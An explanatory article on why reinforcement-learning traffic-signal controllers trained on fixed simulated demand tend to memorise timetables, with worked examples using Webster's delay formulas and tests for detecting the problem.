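# Why reinforcement-learning traffic-signal controllers overfit fixed demand, and what that means for changing traffic

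## Traffic signals, demand and learned controllers

A traffic-signal controller decides which streams of vehicles may cross a junction, in what order and for how long. Ault and Sharon, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, cite urban studies in which delay at signals made up 12 to 55 percent of commuting time. Most controllers on the street follow timings that engineers worked out from traffic counts, or simple rules that react to detectors in the road. Researchers have also trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The training takes place in a simulator, and in many studies the simulated traffic follows one fixed pattern. Real traffic rises, falls and changes direction over a day, and a controller that did well on the simulated pattern may do much worse on other traffic.

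### Timing a single junction

At a junction where a north–south road crosses an east–west road, vehicles from the north and south can move together, and so can vehicles from the east and west, but the two pairs conflict. A phase is a set of movements that do not conflict and receive green together, so this junction needs at least two. Where traffic keeps right, heavy left turns often need their own phases because turning cars have to cross the oncoming stream. The cycle length is the time the signal takes to serve all its phases once, and the green split is how the green time in that cycle is divided among the phases.

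The traffic a phase can carry depends on saturation flow and lost time. Saturation flow is the hourly rate at which a standing queue would cross the stop line if the light stayed green. Lost time is the seconds in each cycle that no vehicle uses, because drivers take a moment to start and the junction has to clear between phases. *Control of Isolated Traffic Signals*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Chabini and Odoni (2002), uses a saturation flow of 1,600 vehicles an hour on each approach and a lost time of 10 seconds a cycle, made up of 2 seconds for each of two phases and 6 seconds when every light is red. The capacity of an approach is its saturation flow multiplied by the fraction of the cycle in which it has usable, or "effective", green. The volume-to-capacity ratio (v/c) is arriving traffic divided by that capacity. When it is above 1, more vehicles arrive in each cycle than can leave,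 and the queue keeps growing.

Timing calculations start from the flow ratio y, which is an approach's arrival rate q divided by its saturation flow s. Where two approaches share a phase, the one with the higher ratio sets the green that the phase needs. In 1958 F. V. Webster published a formula for the cycle length that roughly minimises delay:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

Here L is the total lost time per cycle in seconds, and Y is the sum, over all phases, of the highest flow ratio in each. In a cycle of C seconds, the busiest approaches need Y × C seconds of green and L seconds are lost, so the cycle must last at least L / (1 − Y) seconds to keep queues from building up. Webster's cycle is longer than that minimum, which leaves room for cycles in which more vehicles than average arrive. The University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* explains that a cycle that is too short spends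 too much of each hour on changeovers, while one that is too long keeps drivers waiting.

The remaining green time, C − L, goes to the phases in proportion to their flow ratios, so phase i gets (C − L) × yᵢ / Y. This gives the busiest approach in each phase the same v/c. Chabini and Odoni's midday example has 600 vehicles an hour arriving from the north, 600 from the south, 400 from the west and 300 from the east. The north–south phase has a flow ratio of 600/1,600 = 3/8 and the east–west phase 400/1,600 = 2/8, so Y is 5/8 and the formula gives a cycle of 53 seconds. Of the 43 seconds of green, 26 go to north–south and 17 to east–west. Both phases then run at a v/c of about 0.77.

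Webster also estimated the average delay d, in seconds per vehicle, that such a timing causes on one approach:

d = C(1 − g/C)² / [2(1 − y)] + x² / [2q(1 − x)]

In this formula g is the effective green, x is the v/c of the approach, and q is in vehicles per second. The first term is the uniform delay, which would occur even if cars arrived at even intervals. A queue builds at rate q during the red and drains at rate s − q once the light turns green. The area of this triangle is the total waiting time in one cycle, and dividing it by the qC vehicles that arrive in a cycle gives the term. The second term is the random delay, which occurs when more vehicles happen to arrive in a cycle than the green can discharge, so some have to wait for the next one. Webster's full formula also subtracts a small correction fitted to simulations. Rouphail, Tarko and Li, in *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*,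 put it at around 10 percent of the other two terms, and many calculations leave it out.

For the northern approach at midday, the two terms are about 11 and 7 seconds. Unlike the other term, the random term climbs steeply as v/c nears 1, because it has 1 − x in its denominator, and at 1 the formula is undefined. Rouphail and colleagues attribute this to the formula's assumption that queues settle into a steady average, which they do not do at or above capacity.

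### How conventional controllers respond to demand

A fixed-time plan repeats the same cycle and split whatever traffic arrives, so how well it works depends on how closely that traffic resembles the counts used to compute it. The right plan can change quickly. In the evening peak at Chabini and Odoni's junction, arrivals rise from 1,900 to 2,800 vehicles an hour, which raises Y from 5/8 to 7/8 and Webster's cycle from 53 to 160 seconds, though many authorities cap the cycle below that. Cities therefore store several timings and switch between them by time of day. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, engineers plot the day's volumes in 15-minute steps, mark off the morning peak, evening peak and off-peak periods, count turning vehicles in the busy periods and compute a plan for each period. The manual recommends reviewing the timings every three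 to five years, and sooner if demand rises or turning movements shift by as little as 5 to 10 percent. Even a new plan only matches average traffic. The flow in a single five-minute stretch of the peak hour can run 15 to 20 percent above the mean for that hour, according to the agency's *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*.

Actuated control adds detectors. In the basic version that Rouphail and colleagues describe, each green lasts a minimum time, then continues while the gap between arriving vehicles stays below a set number of seconds, up to a maximum. Cycle length and split therefore depend on the traffic and aren't known in advance. The engineer still chooses the minimum, the maximum and the permitted gap, and poor choices lose much of the benefit. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, call actuated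 control the prevailing practice in the field, which makes it a more demanding benchmark for a learned controller than the fixed-time plans that many studies use.

Adaptive systems recalculate signal timings while traffic flows. The two most familiar, SCOOT from Britain and SCATS from Australia, use detector data from across a network to adjust cycle lengths, splits and offsets (the lag between the start of green at one junction and at the next). They can therefore follow a gradual change in demand without an engineer's intervention. However, Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* that communication and computing loads grow with the network, and that one central failure can disrupt coordination over a wide area. Related systems optimise timings for predicted arrivals, and they perform worse when the forecast of demand or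 turning movements is wrong.

MaxPressure needs no central computer and no forecast. The idea came from radio networks, where Tassiulas and Ephremides used it in 1992 to choose which links should transmit, and Varaiya was among those who carried it over to traffic signals some twenty years later. For a movement from road l to road m, the controller computes a weight

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σₚ r(m, p) · x(m, p)

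where x(l, m) is the queue waiting to make that movement, x(m, p) is the queue on road m that is heading for the next road p, and r(m, p) is the proportion of vehicles on m that go there. It multiplies each weight by the movement's saturation flow, adds up the results within each phase, and gives green to the phase with the largest total, repeating the calculation at regular intervals. Suppose twelve cars wait to enter a road whose own weighted queue is ten, and five cars on a side street wait to enter an empty road. With equal saturation flows the side street gets the green, since its weight is 5 against 2.

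Varaiya proved that this rule keeps the long-run average queue bounded at every level of demand for which some signal control could do so. This is a strong guarantee against changing volumes, but a bounded queue can still be long, and the proof assumes that roads have unlimited room for queues and that turning proportions never change. *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) lists as one of the method's advantages that it needs no knowledge of actual or expected demand. This is true of traffic volume, but the weights contain the turning proportions r(m, p), and Al Asif and colleagues warn that inaccurate proportions can make the pressures, and so the controller, less accurate.

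### The learning problem

A reinforcement-learning controller, or agent, learns how to control the signals instead of following a timing formula or fixed rule. Its decisions are more or less arbitrary at first, and training adjusts them. At each decision point, the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a score called a reward. The rule it learns for mapping observations to actions is its policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Kwesiga and colleagues use a γ of 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions ahead counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

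Their set-up is a useful example because the agent observes so little. The junction has ten approach lanes and eight movements, and the agent receives only the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted. Other designs add speeds, waiting times or queue lengths, with assumed sensor ranges from 50 metres to the whole length of the road. The available actions also vary. Some agents only decide whether to keep the current phase or switch to the next, some pick any phase, and others lengthen or shorten the coming green. In Ault and Sharon's benchmark, RESCO, the agent chooses a combination of compatible movements every ten seconds, and if the phase changes, the first three seconds are yellow. Kwesiga and colleagues offer eight such combinations and block any choice that would violate a real controller's minimum green or clearance times.

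The reward is usually the negative of a congestion measure, most often the total queue on the incoming lanes. Queue length is easy to measure but only loosely related to journey time, so some researchers prefer delay, waiting time or the pressure that MaxPressure uses. Kwesiga and colleagues divide the delay of each vehicle on the approaches by 300 seconds and sum the results. Published comparisons often use a different measure from the training reward, commonly average travel time, which is the mean number of seconds a vehicle takes to cross the simulated network.

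An episode is one run of the simulator, and training may take thousands of them. The simulators are microscopic, meaning they move each vehicle separately according to rules for following the car in front. SUMO, short for Simulation of Urban Mobility, is the usual choice in research. Vissim is a commercial simulator that traffic engineers use, and *VissimRL* (2026) provides a programming layer that connects it to agents for one junction or many. CityFlow appears in many learning papers, but Ault and Sharon object that transport researchers have not calibrated it as rigorously as SUMO, and that the evidence for its agreement with SUMO comes from simplified grid networks.

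Two families of learning algorithm recur in this field. Value-based methods such as the deep Q-network (DQN) train a neural network to estimate the total discounted reward that will follow each action in a given situation. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when it turned out better than expected. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a second network estimates the expected outcome, and the algorithm limits how far one update can move the policy, so a batch of unusual episodes does less damage.

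A single agent controlling 16 junctions, each with eight possible actions, would have to choose among 8¹⁶ combinations, about 281 trillion. Most researchers therefore give each junction its own agent, sometimes with shared neural-network weights or information from neighbouring junctions. Every agent's incoming traffic then depends on what the agents upstream do, and their policies change throughout training. As a result, arrivals at an inner junction can shift even when the traffic entering the network stays the same.

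### Where demand enters

A demand profile describes how many vehicles arrive on each approach, when they arrive, and where they are going. Two common summaries are the turning ratio, which is the share of vehicles on an approach that go left, straight or right, and the origin-destination (O-D) pattern, which is a table of vehicles per hour from each entry of the network to each exit. In a simulation, the experimenter specifies demand before training begins, either as arrival rates and turning ratios or as a list of vehicles with departure times and routes. Ault and Sharon took their demand data from calibrated models of traffic in Cologne and Ingolstadt.

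The queue model that Al Asif and colleagues use shows where these numbers act. For a movement on a road at the edge of the network,

x(t + 1) = x(t) − min(c · S(t), x(t)) + d(t + 1)

where x is the queue, c is the number of vehicles that a green can discharge in one time step, S is 1 if the movement has green and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of new arrivals. The agent controls S. The experimenter controls d, both its average and its variation, and thereby part of the environment's dynamics. A change in demand gives the agent a different problem, even though the junction, the observations and the reward all look the same.

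The agent in Kwesiga and colleagues' study never observes the settings behind d, such as the arrival rate, the turning ratios and the hour of the day. It sees only their effects, as vehicles accumulate in lanes. Ten cars in a lane may be the front of a steady heavy stream or a chance bunch on a quiet road, and the better decision can differ between the two.

In Webster's formulas, the total load, through Y, sets the cycle length, and the balance between phases sets the split. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) similarly says that volume dictates the cycle and turning ratios dictate the split. Turning ratios can also affect the cycle, however, since extra left-turners in a single turning lane can raise Y. The paper adds that standard training environments hold volume and turning ratios constant, so an agent may memorise a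 timetable that suits those values. Many evaluations would not reveal this because they test the finished policy on the same demand used in training, as Kwesiga and colleagues found in reviewing earlier work.

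## How constant demand teaches a timetable

A fixed-time plan is an open-loop controller because traffic has no effect on it, while actuated control and MaxPressure are closed-loop because they react to traffic. A reinforcement-learning agent can also react to traffic, since its policy takes lane counts as input at every decision. But in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, Huang, Chang and colleagues write that agents trained on constant demand tend to converge on a policy that is open-loop in effect, such as "switch phase after 15 seconds". Such a policy still receives the lane counts, but they hardly influence its decisions.

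### How a timer can replace the queue

An example junction has two phases, each serving 600 vehicles an hour with a saturation flow of 1,800. Each cycle loses 10 seconds, 5 after each green. Both flow ratios are 1/3, so their sum, Y, is 2/3, and Webster's formula gives a 60-second cycle with 25 seconds of green for each phase. If an agent follows this timing and one car arrives on each approach every six seconds, exactly five cars are waiting at the red light at the end of every 25-second green.

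Under these conditions, "switch after 25 seconds" and "switch when five cars are waiting at the red light" produce the same light changes, queues and reward, so training on this traffic cannot favour one over the other. The agents that Huang and Kwesiga and colleagues trained receive both the lane counts and the time the current green has lasted, and at constant demand either one is enough to predict the right action.

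The two rules differ as soon as demand changes. If arrivals become 900 an hour on one phase and 300 on the other, the timer still gives each phase 25 seconds of green. Under the five-car rule, the busy phase gets 55 seconds of green because five cars take a minute to gather on the quiet approach. The quiet phase gets 15 seconds because five cars gather on the busy approach in 20 seconds. The cycle is now 80 seconds long, and both queues clear within it.

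A policy can respond to queues and still be overfitted to demand. The five-car rule suits the training demand, just as 25 seconds does, but if arrivals fall to 300 an hour on both phases, it holds each green for 55 seconds, and the average delay is about 21 seconds per vehicle, against 12 under the timer. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) make the same point about actuated control in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. The best queue threshold varies greatly with traffic volume, and engineers have to tune it by hand.

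If the two rules earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one a network learns. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a general mechanism, policy confounding, that favours the shortcut. In one experiment, an agent in a small maze receives a green or purple signal at the start, which determines which of two goals gives a reward. The agent learns one route for each colour. Once it follows these routes reliably, its position shows which signal it received, so the network can stop using its record of the signal without losing reward. Suau and colleagues then tested the agents in a maze where a patch of ice pushed them from one route onto the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal. Their scores in the icy maze rose early in training and fell once they had settled on fixed routes.

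The same could happen at a junction. Early in training the agent switches erratically, so after 25 seconds of green there may be two cars waiting or fifteen, and the network needs the counts of waiting cars. Once its switching becomes regular, elapsed green time is a reliable substitute for those counts, and almost all the new training data come from regular cycles.

The choice of algorithm mattered in the maze. DQN agents, which train on a store of past experience, kept performing well in the icy version when the store held 100,000 steps, because it still contained data from the erratic early period. Their performance fell when it held 10,000. PPO, which trains only on recent behaviour, avoided the problem when the researchers replaced 20 percent of the agent's actions with random ones, although random noise was not enough in another of their test environments. Huang and colleagues use a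 multi-agent version of PPO, so this evidence suggests their agents are more exposed to the problem than DQN agents would be. But Suau and colleagues used small grid worlds and leave open how strong the effect is in realistic tasks.

The argument also depends on how constant the demand is. SUMO spaces the vehicles of a flow equally in time unless the user asks for random departures, so "600 vehicles an hour" can mean one car every six seconds. Without random variation, the spare green in Webster's cycle is unnecessary, and the best cycle is the minimum one, which in the example is 30 seconds with two 10-second greens. Each phase then runs at a v/c of exactly 1, and an agent that learned this timing would have no spare green when a few cars arrived close together.

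When Zheng and colleagues simulated a uniform stream of 550 vehicles per lane per hour in SUMO, their agent achieved almost the same travel time as a fixed plan based on this minimum cycle. On recorded traffic from five junctions in a Chinese city, the same kind of agent had travel times 7 to 40 percent lower than the formula's plan. The agent observed only vehicle counts and the current phase, with no timer. Any regular schedule it followed on the uniform stream must therefore have come from the counts, which rise at a fixed rate during red and so indicate how much time has passed.

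Vissim, the simulator that Huang and colleagues used, can draw the gaps between vehicles from an exponential distribution, according to PTV Group's *Attributes of vehicle inputs*. Arrivals then vary from cycle to cycle even though the average rate is constant. In the example junction, an average of ten cars arrive on each approach per cycle, with a standard deviation of about three, and a 25-second green can discharge at most 12 or 13. When 15 arrive, a longer green would help. Webster's formula gives an average delay of 24.9 seconds per vehicle, of which 9.6 come from random variation. An agent that extends a green after a busy red can therefore earn a noticeably better reward than one that follows the clock. The open-loop account holds only in a weaker form when arrivals are random. A schedule earns a good reward and is easy to find, but the agent still has some incentive to use the counts.

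### Demand as a hidden variable

The five-car rule is tied to the training demand because the right green time for a queue depends on the traffic still to come, which the agent doesn't observe. Suppose ten cars are waiting when a light turns green. At a saturation flow of one car every two seconds, the queue takes 24 seconds to clear if 300 vehicles an hour are arriving behind it, and 40 seconds if 900 are. The right green time differs by 16 seconds, although the agent's observation at the start is the same.

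In reinforcement learning the value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from that state. At a traffic signal the definition needs the arrival rates as a condition:

V(s | λ) = E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s, arrival rates λ ]

Here s is what the agent observes, r is the reward at each step, and λ is the list of arrival rates on the approaches. A network trained only at rates λ₀ learns an estimate close to V(s | λ₀), the expected future reward from s at those rates. Since λ never varies, leaving it out causes no error during training, so no update corrects the omission. The network's weights end up encoding the training arrival rates as if they were a property of the junction, like the number of lanes.

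In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) work out this structure for any system in which an outside process affects what happens next, such as traffic control. They write the value as V(ωₜ, zₜ:∞), where ωₜ is the current observation and zₜ:∞ is the sequence of all outside inputs from then on. When the agent observes the current input, and the next input depends only on that one, the standard theory of fully observed decision problems applies. They show that when the input is hidden, the task is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the best action can depend on information missing from the current observation.

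Mao and colleagues' main example is an agent that sends arriving jobs to one of two servers and observes only the two queue lengths. A burst of large jobs can make a good choice look bad, and a quiet spell can make a poor one look good. During training, they gave information about the actual sequence of arrivals to the value estimate but not to the policy. This made the gradient estimates used to improve the policy 50 times less variable, and the reward in testing was 33 percent higher. They studied noise in training, not changes in demand, but the size of the effect indicates how much of a queue's apparent value can come from the arrivals that follow it.

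Letting the agent observe the arrival rate is not enough to solve the problem, for a reason that Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) give in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They study agents that train on a limited set of contexts and then face others. A context, like a demand profile, stays fixed during an episode and affects how the environment responds. The agent observes the context but has only learned what a few contexts imply, so in a new one it can't be sure which of several environments consistent with its training it is in. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from limited experience. If a traffic agent received the arrival rate as an input but trained only at 600 vehicles an hour, that input would be constant, and nothing in training would determine how the agent should react to 900.

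Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in the training contexts can do arbitrarily worse in new ones than the best available policy. They also show that the best policy generally needs memory, because events during an episode reveal which environment the agent is in. In one demonstration, an agent had to guess the object in a picture until it was right. A DQN agent repeated the same wrong answer on unfamiliar pictures, while a simple variant that ruled out failed guesses did better. A signal controller would make the equivalent mistake if it gave an approach the same 25 seconds of green in every cycle while the queue there grew.

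Memory would help a signal controller estimate demand from queue growth. Zheng and colleagues note that no cars leave during a red light, so the increase in a lane's vehicle count from one step to the next is the arrival rate. This is exact for evenly spaced traffic. With random arrivals, an estimate based on ten cars has a typical error of about 30 percent. Reducing that to 10 percent takes around 100 cars, or ten minutes of observation at 600 vehicles an hour. A policy that acts on a single snapshot of the lanes can't make this estimate, and one with a short memory can make only a rough one.

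*Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2020) examines how agents perform when their observations do or don't distinguish one demand from another. The simulation used a four-by-four grid of junctions on one-way streets and alternated between two traffic patterns with the same total volume. One was balanced, and the other sent three times as many vehicles west to east as north to south. The agents kept learning throughout. Some observed only the stopped vehicles on each approach. Others also observed density, which includes moving vehicles and so indicates the traffic about to join the queue.

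Both groups lost performance when the unbalanced pattern first appeared. When it returned later, the agents with density showed no loss, while those that saw only queues got worse again and had to relearn. The two patterns looked alike to the queue-only agents, so learning one overwrote what they had learned about the other. Alegre and colleagues suggest that better sensors may help more than better algorithms. However, their agents stored values in a table, which has a separate entry for each situation the agents can distinguish. A neural network uses the same weights for all situations, so learning about one can disturb what it has learned about another even when the observations differ.

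### What the memorised timetable costs

The table shows the loss at the example junction. It compares the memorised timetable, 25 seconds of green for each phase in a 60-second cycle, with the timing Webster's formulas give for the new demand. Delays are averages over all vehicles and leave out Webster's small correction term.

| Arrivals per hour on the two phases | Delay under the memorised timetable | Webster's timing for that demand | Delay under Webster's timing |
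|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 (training) | 24.9 s | 25 s and 25 s in a 60 s cycle | 24.9 s |
| 700 and 500 | 37.2 s | 29 s and 21 s in a 60 s cycle | 24.5 s |
| 900 and 300 | Grows without limit | 37.5 s and 12.5 s in a 60 s cycle | 21.6 s |
| 300 and 300 | 13.9 s | 10 s and 10 s in a 30 s cycle | 11.0 s |

At 900 and 300, the total is still 1,200 vehicles an hour, the flow ratios still sum to 2/3, and Webster's cycle is still 60 seconds, so only the split is wrong. The 15 vehicles that arrive on the busy approach each cycle need 30 seconds of green but get 25. The quiet approach needs 10 seconds and also gets 25. The busy phase can serve 750 vehicles an hour and 900 arrive, so its queue grows by 150 an hour. A driver who arrives at the end of the first hour waits about 12 minutes in addition to the usual red-light wait. With the right split, average delay would be lower than under the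 training demand.

Moving only 100 vehicles an hour from one phase to the other raises the average delay by half compared with the right split. Both phases stay below capacity, but the busier one runs at a v/c of 0.93, where the random part of the delay rises steeply with demand.

Halving the traffic on both phases has a milder effect than a wrong split, which can make the junction unstable. Each phase can still serve 750 vehicles an hour, so no queue builds up from one cycle to the next. But the cycle is longer than it needs to be, and drivers wait at red while almost nobody uses the other phase's green. This adds about 3 seconds per vehicle, or a quarter more delay than with the best timing. A rise in volume can make the junction either inefficient or unstable, since queues grow without limit once arrivals on a phase pass 750 an hour.

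The frozen-policy experiment by Alegre and colleagues closely resembles this example in simulation. Their streets have two lanes, so the balanced pattern puts 600 vehicles an hour on each lane, and the unbalanced pattern puts 900 on each west-to-east lane and 300 on each north-to-south lane. They trained agents on the balanced pattern, then turned off learning and switched to the unbalanced one. Waiting time rose rapidly and then kept oscillating. A fixed plan with 35 seconds of green per phase also did worse after the change. That would be expected, because at a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane, the plan serves only about 850 per lane, fewer than the 900 arriving west to east.

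Alegre and colleagues explain the oscillation by noting that some learned actions, such as changing the phase when one direction is congested, still make sense under the new pattern. If they are right, their agents had learned more than a timetable but had still fitted their responses to balanced traffic. A separate source of failure is that the agents chose actions from a table of values, and training would have barely updated the entries for many of the queues they met under the new pattern.

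### Queues that training never produced

Training adjusts a network's outputs only for observations that occur and for similar ones. In the example junction the approaches run at a v/c of 0.8, so a queue of forty cars would be very rare in training. The network still outputs an action for such a queue, but training has done little to make that action sensible. It might keep the light green for the queue, or for an empty road. This problem can affect even a policy that has memorised no schedule and depends heavily on the lane counts.

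*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides the states an agent might face into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent encounters when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are ones it could reach by acting differently, and unreachable states are valid but can't be produced by any policy in the training environment. For a traffic agent, the queues of a normal cycle are on-policy. A long queue that builds up because the other road's green lasted a minute too long is off-policy. Combinations of queues that can arise only under a demand the simulator never generated are unreachable.

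In one study, researchers tested DQN agents on a version of Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player scores by travelling along line segments of a grid. When they filled in a single segment before the game began, the trained agent's reward dropped by a factor of about ten, even though less of the level was left to complete. The agent could perceive the change but hadn't learned what to do in situations slightly different from those on its usual path.

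Changes in demand easily push traffic agents into such situations. In one experiment, *IG-RL* (2020) tested controllers with twice as many vehicles per second as in training and noted that congestion could then exceed anything the agents had experienced. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of their agent on one day of traffic and tested it without further learning on another day with similar volumes. It did well until about 19:00, when traffic rose abruptly, unlike on the training day, and the junction jammed. A version that kept learning during the test kept travel times low.

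That result fits either explanation. The agent may have kept a timing that suited the lower volume, or it may have behaved erratically once queues grew longer than those in training. Memorised timing can also create such queues. In the 900 and 300 example, the busy approach gains two or three cars each cycle, and after twenty minutes it has about fifty more than it should. By then, even a network that used the counts would be far outside its training data.

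A limited detection range can also hide changes in demand. The agents that Huang and colleagues trained count vehicles only within a certain distance of the junction. If that distance is 50 metres and a queued car takes up about seven, the count stops at seven cars per lane, so queues of eight cars and of eighty give the same reading. That reading is familiar from training, so the network isn't extrapolating even though demand has changed.

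### Testing for a memorised timetable

The most direct test is to run the finished policy, with learning switched off, under several demand profiles and compare the green durations with the arrivals. In the example, a policy that responds properly should move from 25 seconds for each phase to about 37.5 and 12.5 seconds when demand becomes 900 and 300. If the greens stay at 25, the agent has memorised a timetable. If they change in ways unrelated to demand, such as staying on one phase for minutes or flickering between phases, the agent is more likely producing arbitrary outputs in unfamiliar states. The profiles should vary both the balance between phases and the total volume, because the five-car rule would pass a test that only changed the balance.

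Another test changes one input while holding the other fixed and records whether the agent's action changes. For example, the elapsed green stays at 25 seconds while the count at the red light drops from five cars to none. A timer-based policy still switches, while a queue-based policy waits. The reverse test holds the count at five and changes the elapsed time. However, 25 seconds of green with no cars waiting may never have occurred in training, in which case the response may be arbitrary and poor evidence of what the agent normally relies on.

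Witty and colleagues alter the simulated game itself, which avoids feeding the agent false readings. The traffic equivalent is to add or remove vehicles in the simulator and let the policy continue from there. They also describe a method that leaves the environment unchanged, in which the agent takes a few random actions mid-episode and then resumes its own policy. At a junction, the experimenter could hold one green for an extra 30 seconds and then hand control back. A policy that had memorised a timetable would give the neglected approach its usual green, while a responsive policy would give it a longer one. These small disturbances keep the queues realistic, so they test for memorised timing without also testing how the network handles extreme congestion.

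Researchers have also examined the network to find which inputs an agent depends on. A common technique, SHAP, divides a model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed. One study discussed in *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of obstacles to real-world use, applied SHAP to a controller at a simulated roundabout. It found that detectors further up the road contributed more to the choice of phase than others, because they are better indicators of congestion. Such a result doesn't settle whether an agent has memorised a schedule. When elapsed green and queue length rise together in every cycle, data from those cycles can't separate their effects. In a SUMO case study in *SPOTting the Future* (2026), SHAP applied to one moment at a time missed signals that mattered for the decision, which became visible when the explanation covered several steps ahead.

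For the busiest of their five junctions, Huang and colleagues plot the green duration of the main phase alongside the number of vehicles on its critical lane, with a fixed 47-second plan for comparison. The green gets shorter when traffic is light and longer when it is heavy. But they trained this agent with varying turning ratios, a method they designed to prevent memorisation. They show no such plot for the agents trained on static ratios, so we can't tell from this one whether those agents had learned a timetable.

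Their other evidence is that the statically trained agents, which had seen only peak traffic, had longer off-peak travel times than MaxPressure and a fixed-time plan. A memorised peak timetable would explain this, but so would poor decisions in unfamiliar light traffic. Constant demand doesn't always have this effect, since agents trained on steady flows in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control at Urban Intersections* (2019) also did well when the flow varied over time. The open-loop account is a plausible explanation of the weakness, and plotting the statically trained agents' green times against demand would be a simple way to check it.

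## Why peak and off-peak traffic pull one policy in different directions

An agent trained on both peak and off-peak traffic to avoid overfitting to a single demand profile can still perform badly in one of the two periods, because they call for different signal timings and produce rewards of very different size. Traffic engineers handle the difference with time-of-day plans. Similarly, according to Huang and colleagues, agents trained on constant demand often need one policy for the peak and another for off-peak hours.

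### Two best timings for one junction

In the two-phase example from the last section, the best timing at peak (600 vehicles an hour on each phase) was 25 seconds of green per phase in a 60-second cycle. Off-peak (300 vehicles an hour on each phase), it was 10 seconds in a 30-second cycle. After 10 seconds of green, an agent that chooses between keeping and switching the phase should therefore usually keep it at peak and switch it off-peak. The best green times change again when arrivals are split unevenly between the phases. One policy can handle all these cases only if its observations show which kind of traffic is present.

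Lane counts provide some of this information if they are precise enough. Alegre and colleagues ran their queue-only agents with queue length divided into either ten levels or four. After the traffic pattern changed, total waiting time was up to three times as high with four levels, because short and long queues that need different actions can then look identical to the agent.

Time-of-day plans switch signal settings by the clock. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives the example of four plans a day, including one for low-volume nights. Junctions lose their coordination while the controllers adjust to a new plan, so FHWA advises engineers to keep changes few and to make sure the benefit of each outweighs the disruption. Switching between learned policies for each period would also depend on the clock, so an accident or an early rush hour would leave the wrong policy in control.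 Each policy could also overfit its own period.

Engineers can use few plans partly because a peak plan works tolerably in light traffic. FHWA reports that timing designed for heavier traffic, short of congestion, also serves lighter traffic with little effect on travel time. At the example junction, the peak plan adds only about 3 seconds to each off-peak driver's delay. Using the off-peak plan during the peak is much worse, because it would run at a v/c of 1 and random bunches of arrivals would build queues that never settle. If one timing has to serve both periods, it should be closer to the peak one.

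### Why busy hours dominate the reward

Most rewards add up delay, waiting time or queue length, and these totals grow faster than traffic does. With the best timing, the average delay at the example junction is 24.9 seconds for 1,200 vehicles an hour at peak, or about 29,900 vehicle-seconds an hour. Off-peak, it is 11.0 seconds for 600 vehicles an hour, or about 6,600 vehicle-seconds, so twice the traffic produces 4.5 times the total delay.

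Running the peak plan off-peak adds about 1,700 vehicle-seconds to the total, an increase of 26 percent. At peak, 1,700 vehicle-seconds is only 5.7 percent of the total. An agent that trains on equal numbers of peak and off-peak hours and maximises the summed reward therefore gains as much from a 5.7 percent improvement at peak as from eliminating the 26 percent increase off-peak.

If a signal uses one fixed cycle with equal greens for both a peak hour and an off-peak hour, total delay is lowest with a cycle of about 57 seconds. That is close to the 60 seconds that suits the peak and far from the 30 that suits the off-peak hour. Real days have more quiet hours than busy ones, which moves the best cycle somewhat toward 30 seconds.

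This weighting is reasonable if a city wants to minimise total waiting, since a second of delay matters equally to a driver at either time. Even with this weighting, a policy that recognised each kind of traffic perfectly could minimise total waiting in both. The conflict arises because some peak and off-peak observations look alike, the two cases share network weights, and training is limited, and large errors at peak produce the largest corrections during that training.

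Minor movements at the same junction face a similar disadvantage. Delaying each driver by 30 seconds on a left turn with 60 vehicles an hour adds 1,800 vehicle-seconds of delay per hour, the same as delaying each driver by two seconds on a movement with 900 vehicles an hour. In one test by Kwesiga and colleagues, an agent trained on three origin-destination patterns beat actuated control on most movements but caused slightly longer delays on two left turns with 60 vehicles an hour each. They attribute this to a reward that minimises overall delay at the junction.

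Huang and colleagues also warn that varying traffic volume between episodes can destabilise training, because waiting time then rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the quality of the policy. They call these changes "misleading signals". At the example junction, total waiting time is about 8,300 vehicle-seconds in a quiet hour under the poorly suited peak plan, and 29,900 in a peak hour under the best plan. Judged by reward alone, the poorly suited plan would therefore appear more than three times better than the best one.

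PPO guards against this by comparing each outcome with an estimate from its second network, the critic. Suppose the reward is minus the number of vehicles waiting, which averages 8.3 at peak and 1.8 off-peak, and the discount factor is 0.99. The expected sum of future rewards is then about −830 at peak and −183 off-peak. If some observation occurs in both periods, the critic's estimate for it will lie in between, perhaps near −500. Outcomes will then be about 320 above the estimate off-peak and 320 below it at peak, whatever the agent did. Running the peak plan off-peak lowers the expected sum by only about 48.

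These errors apply to whichever action the agent happened to take, so they do not consistently favour one action. In principle they average out over many episodes, but until then they add a great deal of noise. Mao and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by giving the critic information about arrivals. It also helps that lane counts usually differ between peak and off-peak.

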